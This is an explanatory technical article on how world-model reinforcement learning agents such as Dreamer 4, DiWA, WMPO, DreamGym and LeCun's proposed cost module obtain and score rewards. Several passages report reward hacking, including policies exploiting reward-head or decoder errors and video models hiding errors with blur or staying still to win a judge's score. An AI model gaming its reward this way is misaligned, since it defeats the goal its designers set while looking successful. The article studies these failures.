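Here q is the reward head, z̃ₕ is the latent state predicted h steps ahead, r is the true reward, and ℓ measures the error. The symbol sg is a stop-gradient, so these errors train only the reward head. Training still includes the ordinary reward loss.

The remaining symbol, u, stands for an explicit memory. Li and colleagues tested the agent mainly in mazes where it has to find a series of targets, many of which it has seen before but can't currently see. Separate networks, which they trained beforehand and froze, record where each target is. As the agent imagines turning and walking, the program updates the current target's direction and distance. In the full method, called executable perceptual memory (EPM), the reward head receives these numbers along with the latent state.

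The table shows average returns for three versions of the agent in two sizes of Memory Maze and in MiniWorld, a maze with different graphics and movement.

| Agent | Memory Maze 9 × 9 | Memory Maze 13 × 13 | MiniWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and critic use the memory | 19.12 | 23.37 | 18.09 |
| The same, with the open-loop loss | 19.69 | 18.98 | 20.83 |
| EPM: the reward head uses the memory too | 25.20 | 30.37 | 21.83 |

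The full method performed best in all three mazes, but the open-loop loss doesn't account for all of the improvement. On its own, the loss made no clear difference in the small maze, lowered the return by 4.39 in the large one, and raised it by 2.74 in MiniWorld. Most of the gain in Memory Maze came from giving the reward head access to the memory. Li and colleagues didn't test that change without the open-loop loss, so it is unclear whether the memory would have been enough on its own.

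The reward head's information also has to be current. In MiniWorld, an agent whose reward head got the target's position, but no updates to it during the imagined walk, had a return of 3.37. An otherwise identical agent whose reward head got no position at all had a return of 18.52. The actor learns from the reward head's scores, and outdated information makes those scores wrong.

EPM shows that a stop-gradient can protect a world model from one set of reward errors while the head keeps improving. The protection is only partial because the ordinary reward errors still train the shared weights. Direction and distance have fixed meanings in the memory, so a programmer could write a rule that gives 1 point when the distance falls below the agent's reach, and apply it to imagined steps, but EPM doesn't do this. Li and colleagues mention another new system, the drone navigator ScanDreamer, which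 does something similar by calculating some of its rewards from a frozen map.

### Rewards for physical robots

The agents described so far all trained in games or simulators, where a program can look up everything the reward rule needs. *DayDreamer* (2022) applied Dreamer to four physical robots, which learned to walk, handle objects and navigate without a simulator, all with the same settings. With a physical robot, somebody has to measure the outcome, using the robot's own sensors, extra equipment or a person's judgement. DayDreamer's abstract doesn't specify who or what computed the reward. In one task, a wheeled robot learned to reach a goal position from camera images alone, so a reward based on its distance from the goal would require a position measurement that the agent didn't have.

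Dreamer uses the reward, whatever its source, as a training target for the reward head. If a faulty sensor gave the robot wrong rewards, the head would learn the fault and repeat it in imagined rollouts.

### The five questions for the Dreamer agents

| Question | Dreamer 1 to 3 | MuDreamer | EPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the reward? | People: game scores, task rules and Minecraft milestones | People: task rules and game scores | People: a rule for reaching targets |
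| What scores imagined steps? | Predicted rewards, then a learned value | Predicted rewards, then a learned value | Predicted rewards that take account of a memory, then a learned value |
| Do reward errors train the shared model? | Yes, along with image errors | Yes, along with value and action errors | The ordinary errors do, the open-loop errors do not |
| Can someone swap the reward without retraining? | No | No | No |
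| Does the reward stay fixed? | The rule does, the reward head does not | The rule does, the reward head does not | The rule does, the reward head does not |

The answers are close to MuZero's, but "no" to the fourth question means less work here. To make the Minecraft agent collect as much sand as possible, someone could calculate the new reward from the inventories recorded in the stored experience and train a new reward head on the result. The actor and critic could then learn the new task in imagination, at first without any new steps in the real game. The model was trained to reproduce images and inventories, so it probably represents sand even though sand never earned reward. It would be least reliable about places where sand is plentiful if the search for diamonds seldom took the agent there.

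The programmer might not need a reward head. DreamerV3's decoder also reproduces the inventory, so a fixed function could score imagined steps by counting the sand in each decoded inventory. Hafner and colleagues use the decoder only to compute errors for training. If its output were used to score imagined steps, the actor would learn to exploit the decoder's mistakes, for instance by seeking states in which it wrongly shows a full load of sand.

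## Dreamer 4 adds reward after the world model is trained

Dreamer 1 to 3 train the reward head with the rest of the world model from the start. In Dreamer 4, the world model first learns to predict video without any reward, and the engineers add a reward head afterwards. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, gives the agent the same goal as DreamerV3, which is to get a diamond in Minecraft. Unlike DreamerV3, the agent learns only from recordings and does not play the real game until the final test.

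The recordings come from OpenAI's VPT project, which hired people to play Minecraft. They contain 2,541 hours of video with the players' mouse and keyboard actions and annotations of game events such as mining a log or crafting planks. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap turned these events into 20 tasks, each with a reward that marks success and is otherwise zero. They therefore chose what counts as success, and the annotations record when it happened.

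### Three phases

Phase 1 trains two networks. The first is a tokenizer with 400 million weights, which compresses each frame into a set of vectors. It learns by reconstructing images with some patches hidden, and is then frozen. The second is a transformer with 1.6 billion weights, which learns to predict the next frame's vectors from earlier frames and actions. It trains by recovering clean vectors from noisy ones. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in four steps.

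None of this training uses reward, and it needs few recorded actions. Most of what the model learns about Minecraft comes from the video alone. In one experiment, the model trained on all the video but had the actions for only 100 hours of it. On a scale where a model trained without actions scores 0% and one trained with all of them scores 100%, its predictions scored 85% on one measure of image quality and 100% on another.

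Phase 2 introduces agent tokens. Tokens are the vectors that a transformer works on, in this case pieces of images and actions. An agent token is an extra one that carries the current task. From its output h, a policy head predicts the player's actions a and a reward head predicts the rewards r. The loss covers the current step and the next eight:

−Σₙ ln p(aₜ₊ₙ | hₜ) − Σₙ ln p(rₜ₊ₙ | hₜ), for n = 0 … 8.

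The first sum is the behaviour cloning loss, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions. Training also keeps the video loss from phase 1 so that the model can still predict.

Phase 3 is reinforcement learning in imagination. It trains only the policy head and a new value head, while the transformer and reward head stay frozen. Each rollout starts from a recorded moment. The transformer predicts the frames, the policy head chooses the actions, and the reward head scores every step. The value head estimates the rewards that would follow the end of the rollout. The program combines the scores and value estimates into λ-returns, using the same formula as the earlier Dreamers.

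### One-way attention

Through attention, each token updates its vector using information from other tokens. A mask determines which tokens it can attend to. In Dreamer 4, agent tokens can attend to all the others, but no other token can attend to them. The task therefore influences the predicted rewards and the choice of actions, but it can influence the predicted frames only through those actions.

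Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap call this mask crucial for avoiding "causal confusion". The task labels come from what players did, so a clip labelled "mine a diamond" is likely to contain one. A world model that received the label might learn that the label predicts diamonds, and would then generate them in imagination for any agent given that task. Because the mask hides the label, changing the task from diamonds to planks while keeping the same actions and random noise produces exactly the same frames. TD-MPC2 has no such guarantee because its dynamics network takes the task as an input.

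### Reward errors still reach the transformer

The mask keeps information in the agent tokens from reaching the other tokens during prediction, but it doesn't stop gradients from flowing the opposite way. The predicted reward depends on information the agent token gets from the image tokens, which the transformer's weights produce. Training on errors in the predicted reward therefore changes the same weights that predict the next frame.

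For example, suppose a very small network has a shared weight of 2 that multiplies an image feature of 3, giving 6. The world model uses this 6 as its prediction of the next state, and the reward head multiplies it by 0.1 to predict a reward of 0.6. If the true reward is 1, the squared error has a gradient of −0.24 with respect to the shared weight. A training step on this error with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight to 2.024, which changes the predicted next state from 6 to 6.072 even though the reward is not an input to that prediction.

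Reward and policy errors almost certainly change the world model's weights in phase 2. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap say they finetune the world model on the video, policy and reward losses together. They mark a stop-gradient in the video loss but none in the loss for the policy and reward heads. They also keep the video loss to preserve the model's existing abilities, which would be unnecessary if its weights couldn't change. The program divides each loss by its typical size, so the image loss doesn't outweigh the reward loss just because it covers far more predicted numbers.

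Reward training cannot change Dreamer 4's tokenizer, however, because the tokenizer is frozen during phase 2. The same image produces the same vectors before and after that phase, and only the transformer's use of them can change. In Dreamer 1 to 3, reward errors also train the encoder, so they can change what the latent state means.

A stop-gradient could keep the reward errors out of the transformer too. *Dreamer V4*, a small independent reproduction by the developer vijayabhaskar-ev, includes a test that a stop-gradient at the agent token's output blocks gradients into the dynamics model. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) takes a similar approach with DreamerV3 and two related agents. During pretraining, task rewards train a separate predictor and can't shape the world model. In Dreamer 4, a stop-gradient at the output would have a drawback, because the agent tokens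 have to learn which information to use from the image tokens, and that learning happens inside the transformer.

### Hansen and Wang's test with and without reward gradients

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) tested how much the reward errors change the model's predictions. They pretrained a reproduction of Dreamer 4 with 350 million weights on video from 200 simulated tasks, including robot control and arcade games, then trained its dynamics model for another 30,000 steps in two ways. One version also trained a reward head and let its errors pass back into the dynamics model, while the other used no rewards.

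The comparison uses six measures, averaged over all 200 tasks on clips that the model had not trained on:

- Reconstruction is how accurately the tokenizer reproduces an image, in decibels.
- Action sensitivity is how many times larger the prediction error becomes when the program swaps in actions from other clips.
- Rollout gain is how much better the predicted video is than simply repeating the last frame, in decibels.
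- Round-trip error is how much a predicted latent state changes when the program turns it into an image and encodes it again.
- Instability is how much the prediction shifts between the later steps of noise removal.
- Seed variance is how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise.

The last three are warning signs that the model is hallucinating, which means producing plausible video that differs from what would really happen. Hansen and Wang divide them by the amount of motion in the scene.

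| Measure | Better if | Without reward | With reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Higher | 35.67 | 35.68 | +0.01 |
| Action sensitivity | Higher | 1.67 | 1.62 | −0.05 |
| Rollout gain | Higher | 3.01 | 3.14 | +0.13 |
| Round-trip error | Lower | 1.306 | 1.318 | +0.012 |
| Instability | Lower | 0.304 | 0.286 | −0.018 |
| Seed variance | Lower | 0.515 | 0.510 | −0.005 |

Four measures improved slightly with reward and two got slightly worse, but Hansen and Wang found no significant difference. The change in reconstruction is probably noise, since reconstruction depends only on the tokenizer, which stays frozen while the dynamics model trains. For comparison, when Hansen and Wang trained the dynamics model for 30,000 more steps with equal time on every task, its rollout gain rose by 0.68 and its action sensitivity by 0.27 over the original model.

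This result agrees with the DreamerV2 experiment, in which the agent did about as well overall without reward gradients. But the six measures describe general accuracy, and a model could start predicting success too often without changing these averages much, because tasks succeed in only a few frames. The experiment also left out the policy loss, which updates Dreamer 4's transformer along with the reward loss, and its model was about a sixth the size of Dreamer 4.

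### Why successful clips don't train the video predictions

Successes are rare in the recordings, so Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap give the heads extra examples of them. Half of the training clips are sampled uniformly from all the recordings, and the other half show the player accomplishing one of the tasks. The cloning loss uses only the successful half, because there is little point in copying failures, while the video loss uses only the uniform half, "to avoid optimistic generations".

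The optimism would arise in a task like digging for diamonds, where the image doesn't show what is behind a block of stone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 uniformly sampled clips show someone digging at the right depth, and one of those 50 ends in a diamond. The model should learn that such digging succeeds 2% of the time. Adding 1,000 clips chosen because they end in a diamond would give 1,050 clips of digging and 1,001 diamonds, a success rate of 95%. A model trained on the combined set would predict diamonds behind nearly every block, and an agent practising in that model would learn to dig anywhere.

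Even a perfect reward head wouldn't prevent this, because it would correctly reward diamonds that don't exist in the real game. Similarly, the Doom agent was rewarded for surviving in its dream in ways that didn't work in the real game.

Hansen and Wang found some evidence that training only on skilled play produces a narrower model. They finetuned their model on 50 runs per task, from either expert policies or people playing freely, and tested it on ten tasks that were new to it. On expert runs, the two versions had similar rollout gains, 2.64 for the one trained on expert data and 2.20 for the one trained on human play. On human play, the gains were 3.04 for the expert-data version and 5.58 for the human-play version. Despite this gap, planning with either version gave the same average task score, 0.362.

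Despite Dreamer 4's precaution, the successful clips still affect the shared weights. In phase 2, the cloning loss trains on those clips, and its gradients update the transformer. These updates affect how the transformer represents a scene, but the video loss never trains it to predict that success comes next.

### Practising with a reward head that nothing corrects

Dreamer 1 to 3 keep collecting experience in the real environment, where new rewards can expose a mistake in the reward head. In phase 3 of Dreamer 4, the agent receives no real reward and the reward head stays fixed. If the head rewards a blurred inventory slot as if it held a stack of planks, the policy can learn to produce the blur, and the mistake will remain until somebody tests the agent in the game.

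This could plausibly happen with inventories. When a person played inside the world model, it simulated 14 of 16 activities well enough for the player to complete them, including building a wall and riding a boat. But items in the inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time, and eight of the 20 tasks give reward for crafting an item. The model's context also covers only the last 9.6 seconds.

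Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap write on the project page for *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that the reward model has "accurately learned to identify task success even for imagined scenarios". The page illustrates this with imagined sequences from two tasks but gives no error rate.

More practice in imagination can't remove a systematic error. Timor and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE, a basic method for training a policy, which estimates from K rollouts how the policy should change. If the rewards are biased, the expected squared error of that estimate is

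V / K + D²,

where V is the variance from a single rollout and D is the size of the false push that the bias gives the policy. With V = 4 and D = 0.5, the error is 0.5 after 16 rollouts and 0.2525 after 1,600. It never falls below 0.25. Random errors that average to zero cause only the first term, so more rollouts do reduce their effect. A bias that adds the same amount whatever the policy does is harmless, because then D is zero.

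They also found, in a synthetic control task, that reward errors shrink much faster with more data than errors in predicting the next state. According to their fitted curves, ten times as much data cuts the reward error by about 89% and the state error by about 22%. This suggests the world model may be the bigger problem for an agent like Dreamer 4. But the result may not apply to the diamond task, because most of the 2,541 hours contain no example of the reward.

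Two features of Dreamer 4 limit the damage. Its loss penalises the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the cloned policy, which keeps it close to human play, where the world model and the reward head have the most data. The policy update also uses only whether an action did better or worse than the value head predicted, not by how much. If the value head predicted a return of 0.50, a return of 0.52 counts as much as a return of 5. An exaggerated reward therefore can't dominate an update, but a small error still has its full effect if it makes a slightly bad action look slightly good.

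### Iron pickaxes and a few diamonds

For the test, the agent played 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game, each in a new random world and with an empty inventory. It received a fixed list of 25 instructions, from mining 10 logs and crafting 20 planks to mining diamonds. The table compares Dreamer 4 with three agents that only copy the recorded players. The first starts from random weights, the second starts from Google's Gemma 3, a model trained on images and text, and the third is Dreamer 4 before phase 3.

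| Item obtained (% of episodes) | Full Dreamer 4 | Cloning from scratch | Cloning from Gemma 3 | Cloning from the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Imagination training raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to reach one in successful episodes from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. It barely changed the results for easy items, which the cloned policy already obtained nearly every time. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, though it did so in only about seven of the 1,000 episodes.

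These gains are good evidence that the reward head is right often enough to be useful, since a policy that had mainly learned to exploit the reward head's errors would have done worse in the real game. They don't show how many of the remaining failures come from the reward head, the world model or the policy.

Most of the improvement over cloning from scratch came earlier, when starting with the world model raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 16.9%. Phase 1 used no reward, so a large part of Dreamer 4's skill doesn't depend on reward. The exact share is uncertain because the third cloning agent had also trained on the reward loss in phase 2, and Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report no version trained without that loss.

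Training in imagination may not always improve the policy. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)*, by vijayabhaskarev, reports results for the small reproduction on a task of catching a ball in a cup. The cloned policy caught it in 32% of 50 episodes and the policy trained in imagination in 38%, a difference that could easily be chance.

### The five questions for Dreamer 4

| Question | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|
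| Who writes the reward? | People: 20 tasks based on annotated game events |
| What scores imagined steps? | Predicted rewards, then a learned value |
| Do reward errors train the shared model? | Not in phase 1, almost certainly in phase 2, not in phase 3 |
| Can someone swap the reward without retraining? | Only for another of the 20 tasks |
| Does the reward stay fixed? | The event rule does, and so does the reward head during phase 3; the value head does not |

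The answer to the third question depends on how much of the transformer is trained in phase 3. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap found that training all of it brings small further benefits but takes more computation. It would also let reward errors into the shared weights again, because the reward loss would have to continue to keep the reward head working.

Dreamer 4 also prevents reward from influencing the world model in a less obvious way, through the choice of data. Unlike PETS and the earlier Dreamers, it collects no data of its own, and its recordings existed before anyone defined its 20 tasks. The players had their own goals, though, and the model learned most about what they chose to do.

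Someone who wanted the agent to collect sand could therefore go back to the transformer from the end of phase 1, before any reward had affected it. They would still have to find where players picked up sand in the recordings, train new heads on those moments, and repeat the practice in imagination. A hand-written function that counts sand would be harder to attach than in DreamerV3, whose decoder outputs the inventory as numbers. Dreamer 4 receives only screen images, so the function would have to read the count from an imagined picture of the inventory, which is one of the things the model generates least reliably.

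## Robot agents whose reward comes from a learned judge

A hand-written reward for Dreamer 4 would have to read a number from a generated picture. Training a robot arm in imagination poses a similar problem, because a camera image contains no number for how far a drawer is open. Video games sometimes display text that a rule can check. *SIMA 2* (2025) tests DeepMind's agent for 3D games on many tasks using written rules that recognise this text. For some tasks the text must stay on the screen for several seconds, so that the agent can't pass by accident. Where such a rule was hard to write, five people rated each video.

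When a robot opens a drawer, no text appears to confirm it, and people can't watch millions of imagined steps. Several recent robot systems therefore use a network trained to judge success, and its scores serve as the reward.

### A success classifier on a frozen world model

In *DiWA*, Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues (2025) wanted to improve a robot's skills without more practice on the robot. They trained a world model on six hours of recordings in which people moved a simulated robot arm around a table with no set task. The model was like DreamerV2's but had no reward head, and they froze it after training.

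For each of eight skills, such as opening a drawer, they trained a small classifier on 50 demonstrations:

1. The frozen encoder turns each moment of a demonstration into a latent state of 2,048 numbers.
2. Frames that show the finished task become positive examples, and a random 15% of the other frames become negative ones.
3. One loss penalises wrong labels, and a second moves matching pairs of examples closer together than non-matching pairs.
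4. The classifier outputs a probability of success, which DiWA uses as the reward for an imagined step.

On test frames, the classifiers had an average precision of 0.89 (the share of frames marked as successes that were real ones) and a recall of 0.98 (the share of real successes they found). A standard image network trained on the same demonstrations matched the recall but had a precision of only 0.41. Chandra and colleagues also used the image network to label the play recordings with rewards, then trained a standard offline method on them. Every run diverged, partly because of the false successes.

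A classifier trained on the world model's features is a much better judge when demonstrations are scarce, but it is tied to one encoder. Retraining the encoder would change the features for the same image, so the classifier would need retraining too. The classifier also can't recognise anything the encoder has discarded.

The classifier's training data may also contain nothing like a drawer that slips shut after a bad pull, because expert demonstrations succeed and the negative examples are mostly moments on the way to success. The classifier is trained on latent states computed from real images but scores latent states imagined by the world model. EPM's open-loop loss addresses the same mismatch for Dreamer's reward head.

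Chandra and colleagues also tried a written reward. They trained another world model with access to the simulator's record of the scene, decoded its latent states back into that record, and applied a reward function to the result. This often worked better than a classifier on the same world model. The result is direct evidence that a fixed function can score a learned model's imagined steps, though training the decoder requires the true positions of objects. They had only camera images from their physical robot, so they used classifiers there.

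### How *Dream to Remember* scores imagined steps

*Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) reuses DiWA's classifiers to teach a robot several tasks in sequence without losing earlier skills. The robot's frozen policy turns random noise into a short series of actions. Training changes only a small steering module, which learns to choose the noise, and the value network that helps train that module.

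DiWA's reward is a probability, whereas Tharwat and colleagues give a reward of 1 for each imagined step the classifier labels a success and 0 for any other. They end a rollout once the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.90, which keeps rollouts short and stops the module from collecting reward after it has finished the task.

The table applies these rules to two invented rollouts with a limit of 36 steps, ignoring the slight discount.

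| Success probability | Reward without the stopping rule | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 from step 3 onwards | 34 | 1 |
| 0.70 from step 3 onwards | 34 | 34 |

The stopping rule works as intended in the first rollout, but in the second, a state that the classifier rates as doubtful can earn far more than a clear success because the rollout never ends. Tharwat and colleagues don't report a module that learned to exploit this.

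To preserve old skills, the world model generates rollouts of earlier tasks, and training penalises the module for selecting different noise than it did before. This rehearsal needs no reward, and the classifier only determines when each rollout ends.

In CALVIN, the simulator that DiWA also used, the module learned eight tasks in sequence entirely in imagination. Average success rose from 63.7% to 74.8%, while steering without rehearsal finished at 63.6%. On a physical arm, success rates on three tasks started at 50 to 55% and rose by 20 to 40 percentage points, with 20 trials per task. The classifiers must have been right fairly often for practice in imagination to help this much.

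Tharwat and colleagues also used the classifiers for planning. The frozen policy generated 25 action sequences, the world model simulated each one, and the program picked at random from the ten that most increased the predicted chance of success. This method reached only 65.1%, compared with 79.8% for steering modules trained on one task each. The planner planned just four actions ahead and could choose only from the sequences the policy generated.

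### Why the second world model got no judge

On another benchmark, LIBERO, Tharwat and colleagues used a public robot policy and a public world model, A2World, neither of which had been trained on the eight new tasks. They trained the steering module in the simulator, with the benchmark's own success signal as its reward, and used A2World only for rehearsal.

The researchers trained no reward model on A2World's latent states because A2World wasn't accurate enough to practise in. To test its accuracy, they gave it the opening scenes and recorded actions of real demonstrations and let it generate the rest. They trained one policy to copy the generated versions and another to copy the originals. On four groups of familiar tasks, the two policies' success rates were within seven percentage points of each other. On new tasks, the policy trained on real demonstrations succeeded 74.9% of the time,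 while the policy trained on generated ones succeeded 19.6% of the time.

As with Dreamer 4's imagined diamonds, a perfect judge wouldn't have helped. Rehearsal is less sensitive to errors in the world model, because it only needs states similar enough to the real ones to retrain the module on its earlier choices. With A2World's rehearsal, the module scored 74.9% on the new tasks at the end of the sequence, compared with 10.4% for the original policy.

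### Keeping the policy close to its demonstrations

When the reward comes from a classifier, both systems penalise the policy for moving far from its original behaviour, as Dreamer 4 does. When Chandra and colleagues removed this penalty, the policy succeeded often in imagination but much less often in the test environment. When they made the penalty ten times stronger than usual, the policy barely improved on the original.

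They attribute the failure to errors in the world model, but misclassifications by the frozen classifier could also have contributed. Tharwat and colleagues saw similar failures with a weak penalty and mention both model exploitation and reward hacking as possible causes.

They drop the penalty when the simulator supplies the reward, arguing that "there is nothing to exploit". That is reasonable for a simple test of whether a drawer is open, though a hand-written reward can have loopholes too.

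### A judge that watches the generated video

In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) use a judge that doesn't depend on the world model's features. The world model generates video of a robot at work, and a separate network judges it eight frames at a time. They trained this network on real attempts by the robot's own policy, so its negative examples include failures as well as the early parts of successes.

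A video earns a reward of 1 if any eight-frame clip scores above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A long video therefore has many chances to be wrongly counted as a success. If one clip in 1,000 were wrongly accepted, and the errors were independent, a failed attempt with 200 clips would earn the reward 18% of the time. The real risk is lower because neighbouring clips overlap, and Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold on validation data. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, above 0.95 on every task.

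The world model was also finetuned on the robot's own attempts, because a model trained only on successes couldn't generate failures accurately. Even so, in one reported case, a square part jams on its peg in reality but not in the generated video.

Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 33.6% to 57.6% with 1,280 real attempts for training the world model and the judge. On a physical robot it rose from 53% to 70%, which is about five more successes in 30 trials.

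### One model for the world and the verdict

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, which trains language-model agents for tasks such as using websites. One language model receives the agent's action, writes out its reasoning, and then produces both the next state and the reward, so there is no separate judge. The reward is 1 if the agent has completed the task at the final step and 0 otherwise. The model uses the same weights to generate new tasks for practice.

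DreamGym's model trains on recorded steps that another language model has annotated with explanations of why each action led to the next state and reward. It learns to reproduce these explanations and predict the next state, so a wrong explanation of a reward changes the weights that simulate the website. Dreamer 4's reward head also shares weights with its world model, but it has its own output layer.

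Suppose the model has learned that clicking "Buy" always completes an order. It may then describe a confirmation page for an order with no delivery address and award the point. A separate judge might also accept the page, but it would have some chance of detecting the missing address. Training this way can still be useful. Chen and colleagues report that agents trained only on DreamGym's synthetic experience matched agents trained with standard methods in real environments.

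### When the judge trains the world model

*Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to train the world model itself. The model receives a starting image and a description of a robot task, and generates a video of the robot doing it. Each denoising step counts as an action, and the judge rewards the finished video. The world model is therefore the policy, and any error in the reward directly changes what it generates.

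They first trained with two general-purpose video judges, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. The scores barely moved and the videos hardly improved. Among the videos they found four kinds of reward hacking:

- Blur, shadows or objects in the way hid physical errors.
- The robot stayed still or made only trivial movements, which avoided mistakes.
- The background became simpler, leaving less to get wrong.
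- The video matched the description superficially but broke physical laws.

In one example, a robot was supposed to separate two cans. VideoAlign gave the video 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality, which doesn't measure success at the task, but only 0.35 for matching the description, so it had partly detected the problem. Since the scores didn't climb during training, these examples are better evidence that the judges reward bad videos than that training exploited the judges.

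The proposed remedy is a longer procedure built around a multimodal language model, Doubao 2.1 Pro. The model first describes 32 frames without seeing the instruction, so that the instruction can't influence the description. It separately turns the instruction into a fixed list of requirements. It then compares the description with the list, re-examines doubtful frames using a motion tracker and a measure of how surprising the video is, and checks its assessment for missing or invented requirements.

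A written formula turns the assessment into a number:

(0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V) × (0.5 + 0.5P),

where T rates task completion, P physical plausibility and V visual quality. In one demonstration the robot never picks up the green cube it was told to move, so T is 0. With P = 1 and V = 0.8, the formula still gives 0.28. A final rule therefore sets the reward to zero if the task has clearly failed or if the video doesn't show enough to tell.

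Li, Lin and colleagues tested the procedure on 180 videos. Sixty showed a failure or an unclear outcome, which should earn no reward, and 20 from a set designed to mislead the judge showed real progress.

| Judge | Reasonable scores | Credit for failed or unclear videos (of 60) | Zero for videos with progress (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign | 19.4% | 60 | 0 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 23.3% | 60 | 0 |
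| Doubao scoring directly | 73.3% | 50 | 1 |
| Procedure without the final rule | 96.7% | 48 | 3 |
| Full procedure | 98.9% | 0 | 0 |

The final rule accounted for most of the drop in false credit, from 48 videos to none. With a smaller language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the number fell from 51 to three. The learned judge often recognised a failure, but the weighted sum still included credit for good appearance. The weighted reward for video compression had a related weakness.

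The table probably makes the procedure look better than it is. The team revised the procedure through 16 versions using these same videos, and Doubao also decided which scores were reasonable. The count of false credit puts the two older judges at a disadvantage because their graded scores are rarely exactly zero.

The full training procedure raised accuracy on questions about the robot videos by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points across three world models. Some of that gain may come from a new method of varying the videos, which the team introduced at the same time. The team didn't test whether the trained models help control a robot. This is worth testing because a model rewarded for showing success may learn to show it too often, which is the optimism that Dreamer 4's designers tried to keep out of their video training.

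### Separate weights, shared features

Keeping a judge's weights separate doesn't always make it independent of the world model, or protect the world model from its errors.

| System | What the judge reads | Judge's weights | Do reward errors train the world model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiWA and *Dream to Remember* | Latent states | Separate | No |
| WMPO | Generated video | Separate | No |
| DreamGym | Text, including its own | Shared with the world model | Yes |
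| *Reward as an Agent* | Generated video | Separate | Yes, by design |

A judge that takes video as input can be reused with another world model if the new videos look similar enough, while DiWA's classifiers would need retraining on a new set of features. The judge in *Reward as an Agent* is the easiest to separate from the world model, since it is a language model accessed over the internet, but its scores shape the world model more directly than any reward head does.

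### The five questions for *Dream to Remember*

| Question | Practice in imagination | Practice in the LIBERO simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the reward? | Nobody: a classifier learns it from labelled demonstrations | People: the benchmark's test of success |
| What scores imagined steps? | The classifier's verdict and a learned value | Nothing: imagined steps serve only for rehearsal |
| Do reward errors train the shared model? | No, the world model is frozen | No, the world model is frozen |
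| Can someone swap the reward without retraining? | No | No |
| Does the reward stay fixed? | The classifier does, the learned value does not | The test does, the learned value does not |

The fourth answer is "no" because the steering module has to practise again, which takes about an hour in CALVIN and 30 minutes for the physical robot. The world model can stay as it is. Someone who wanted the robot to leave the drawer half open would also need demonstrations that stop halfway and a new classifier trained on them. They couldn't read the classifier to find out what it classifies as half open, so they would have to test it on drawers at different positions, including positions where no demonstrator had left the drawer.

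## LeCun's immutable cost module and the planners built so far

Nobody can read what these learned models reward. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an agent with an objective that people would write and that learning could never change. His position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), contains no experiments. He and others have since built several planners in the same line of work, but these take their objective from an image of the goal.

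### A cost that must not learn

LeCun's agent minimises a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. A perception module estimates the current state, an actor proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module scores those states, and the actor revises its proposal until the total cost is low. The agent then carries out the first action or first few and plans again.

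The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

IC, the intrinsic cost, measures how bad the current state is. For a robot, LeCun suggests cost terms for excessive force on the body and a nearly empty battery, as well as social drives such as finding people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary from the same year, adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. LeCun argues that neither learning nor outside modification should be able to change the intrinsic cost, so as to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

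TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. A memory stores each state s with its time τ and its intrinsic cost. Training retrieves an old state and the cost that followed after a delay δ, then reduces

(IC(s at τ + δ) − TC(s at τ))².

Suppose a robot reaches towards a stove, the critic predicts a cost of 0.1, and two seconds later the heat sensor produces a cost of 0.8. The squared error is 0.49, and training raises the critic's estimate for reaching towards stoves. The memory can also hold states that the world model only predicted, so training may carry the world model's errors into the critic's estimates.

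The intrinsic cost in this design is a weighted sum of immutable terms, but another module, the configurator, sets the weights for the task at hand. Suppose a shortcut over rubble has a force cost of 0.6 and a battery cost of 0.1, while a detour has 0.1 and 0.4. With both weights at 1, the detour has the lower total cost, 0.5 against 0.7. If the configurator lowers the weight on force to 0.2, the shortcut has the lower total, 0.22 against 0.42, although neither cost function has changed.

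The design also doesn't keep the objective out of the world model. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the gradient of the cost can reach the world model and perception "for planning, reasoning, and learning". In planning, the gradient changes only the proposed actions. If it also changed the world model's weights to lower the cost, the model could learn to predict low-cost futures instead of accurate ones. LeCun presumably doesn't want that, but the paper doesn't rule it out. He also suggests adding prediction heads for variables known to matter to a class of tasks, which would deliberately shape the latent state around those variables.

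The ban on outside modification also means that if the designers write a bad intrinsic cost, nobody can correct it in that agent.

### Task objectives and guardrails

In April 2026, LeCun presented a simpler version in a lecture at Brown University. By then he was also working at AMI Labs, which builds agents around world models. In the slides, *World Models: Enabling the next AI revolution* (2026), a task objective measures whether the predicted outcome accomplishes the task, and guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints". The diagram for a multi-step plan places guardrail costs along the way and a task cost at the end.

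Planning can also happen at several levels, each with its own guardrails. In LeCun's example, someone in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. The top level minimises the distance to Paris and gives the level below a subgoal, which is to minimise the distance to the airport. That level produces further subgoals, such as going down to the street and taking a taxi.

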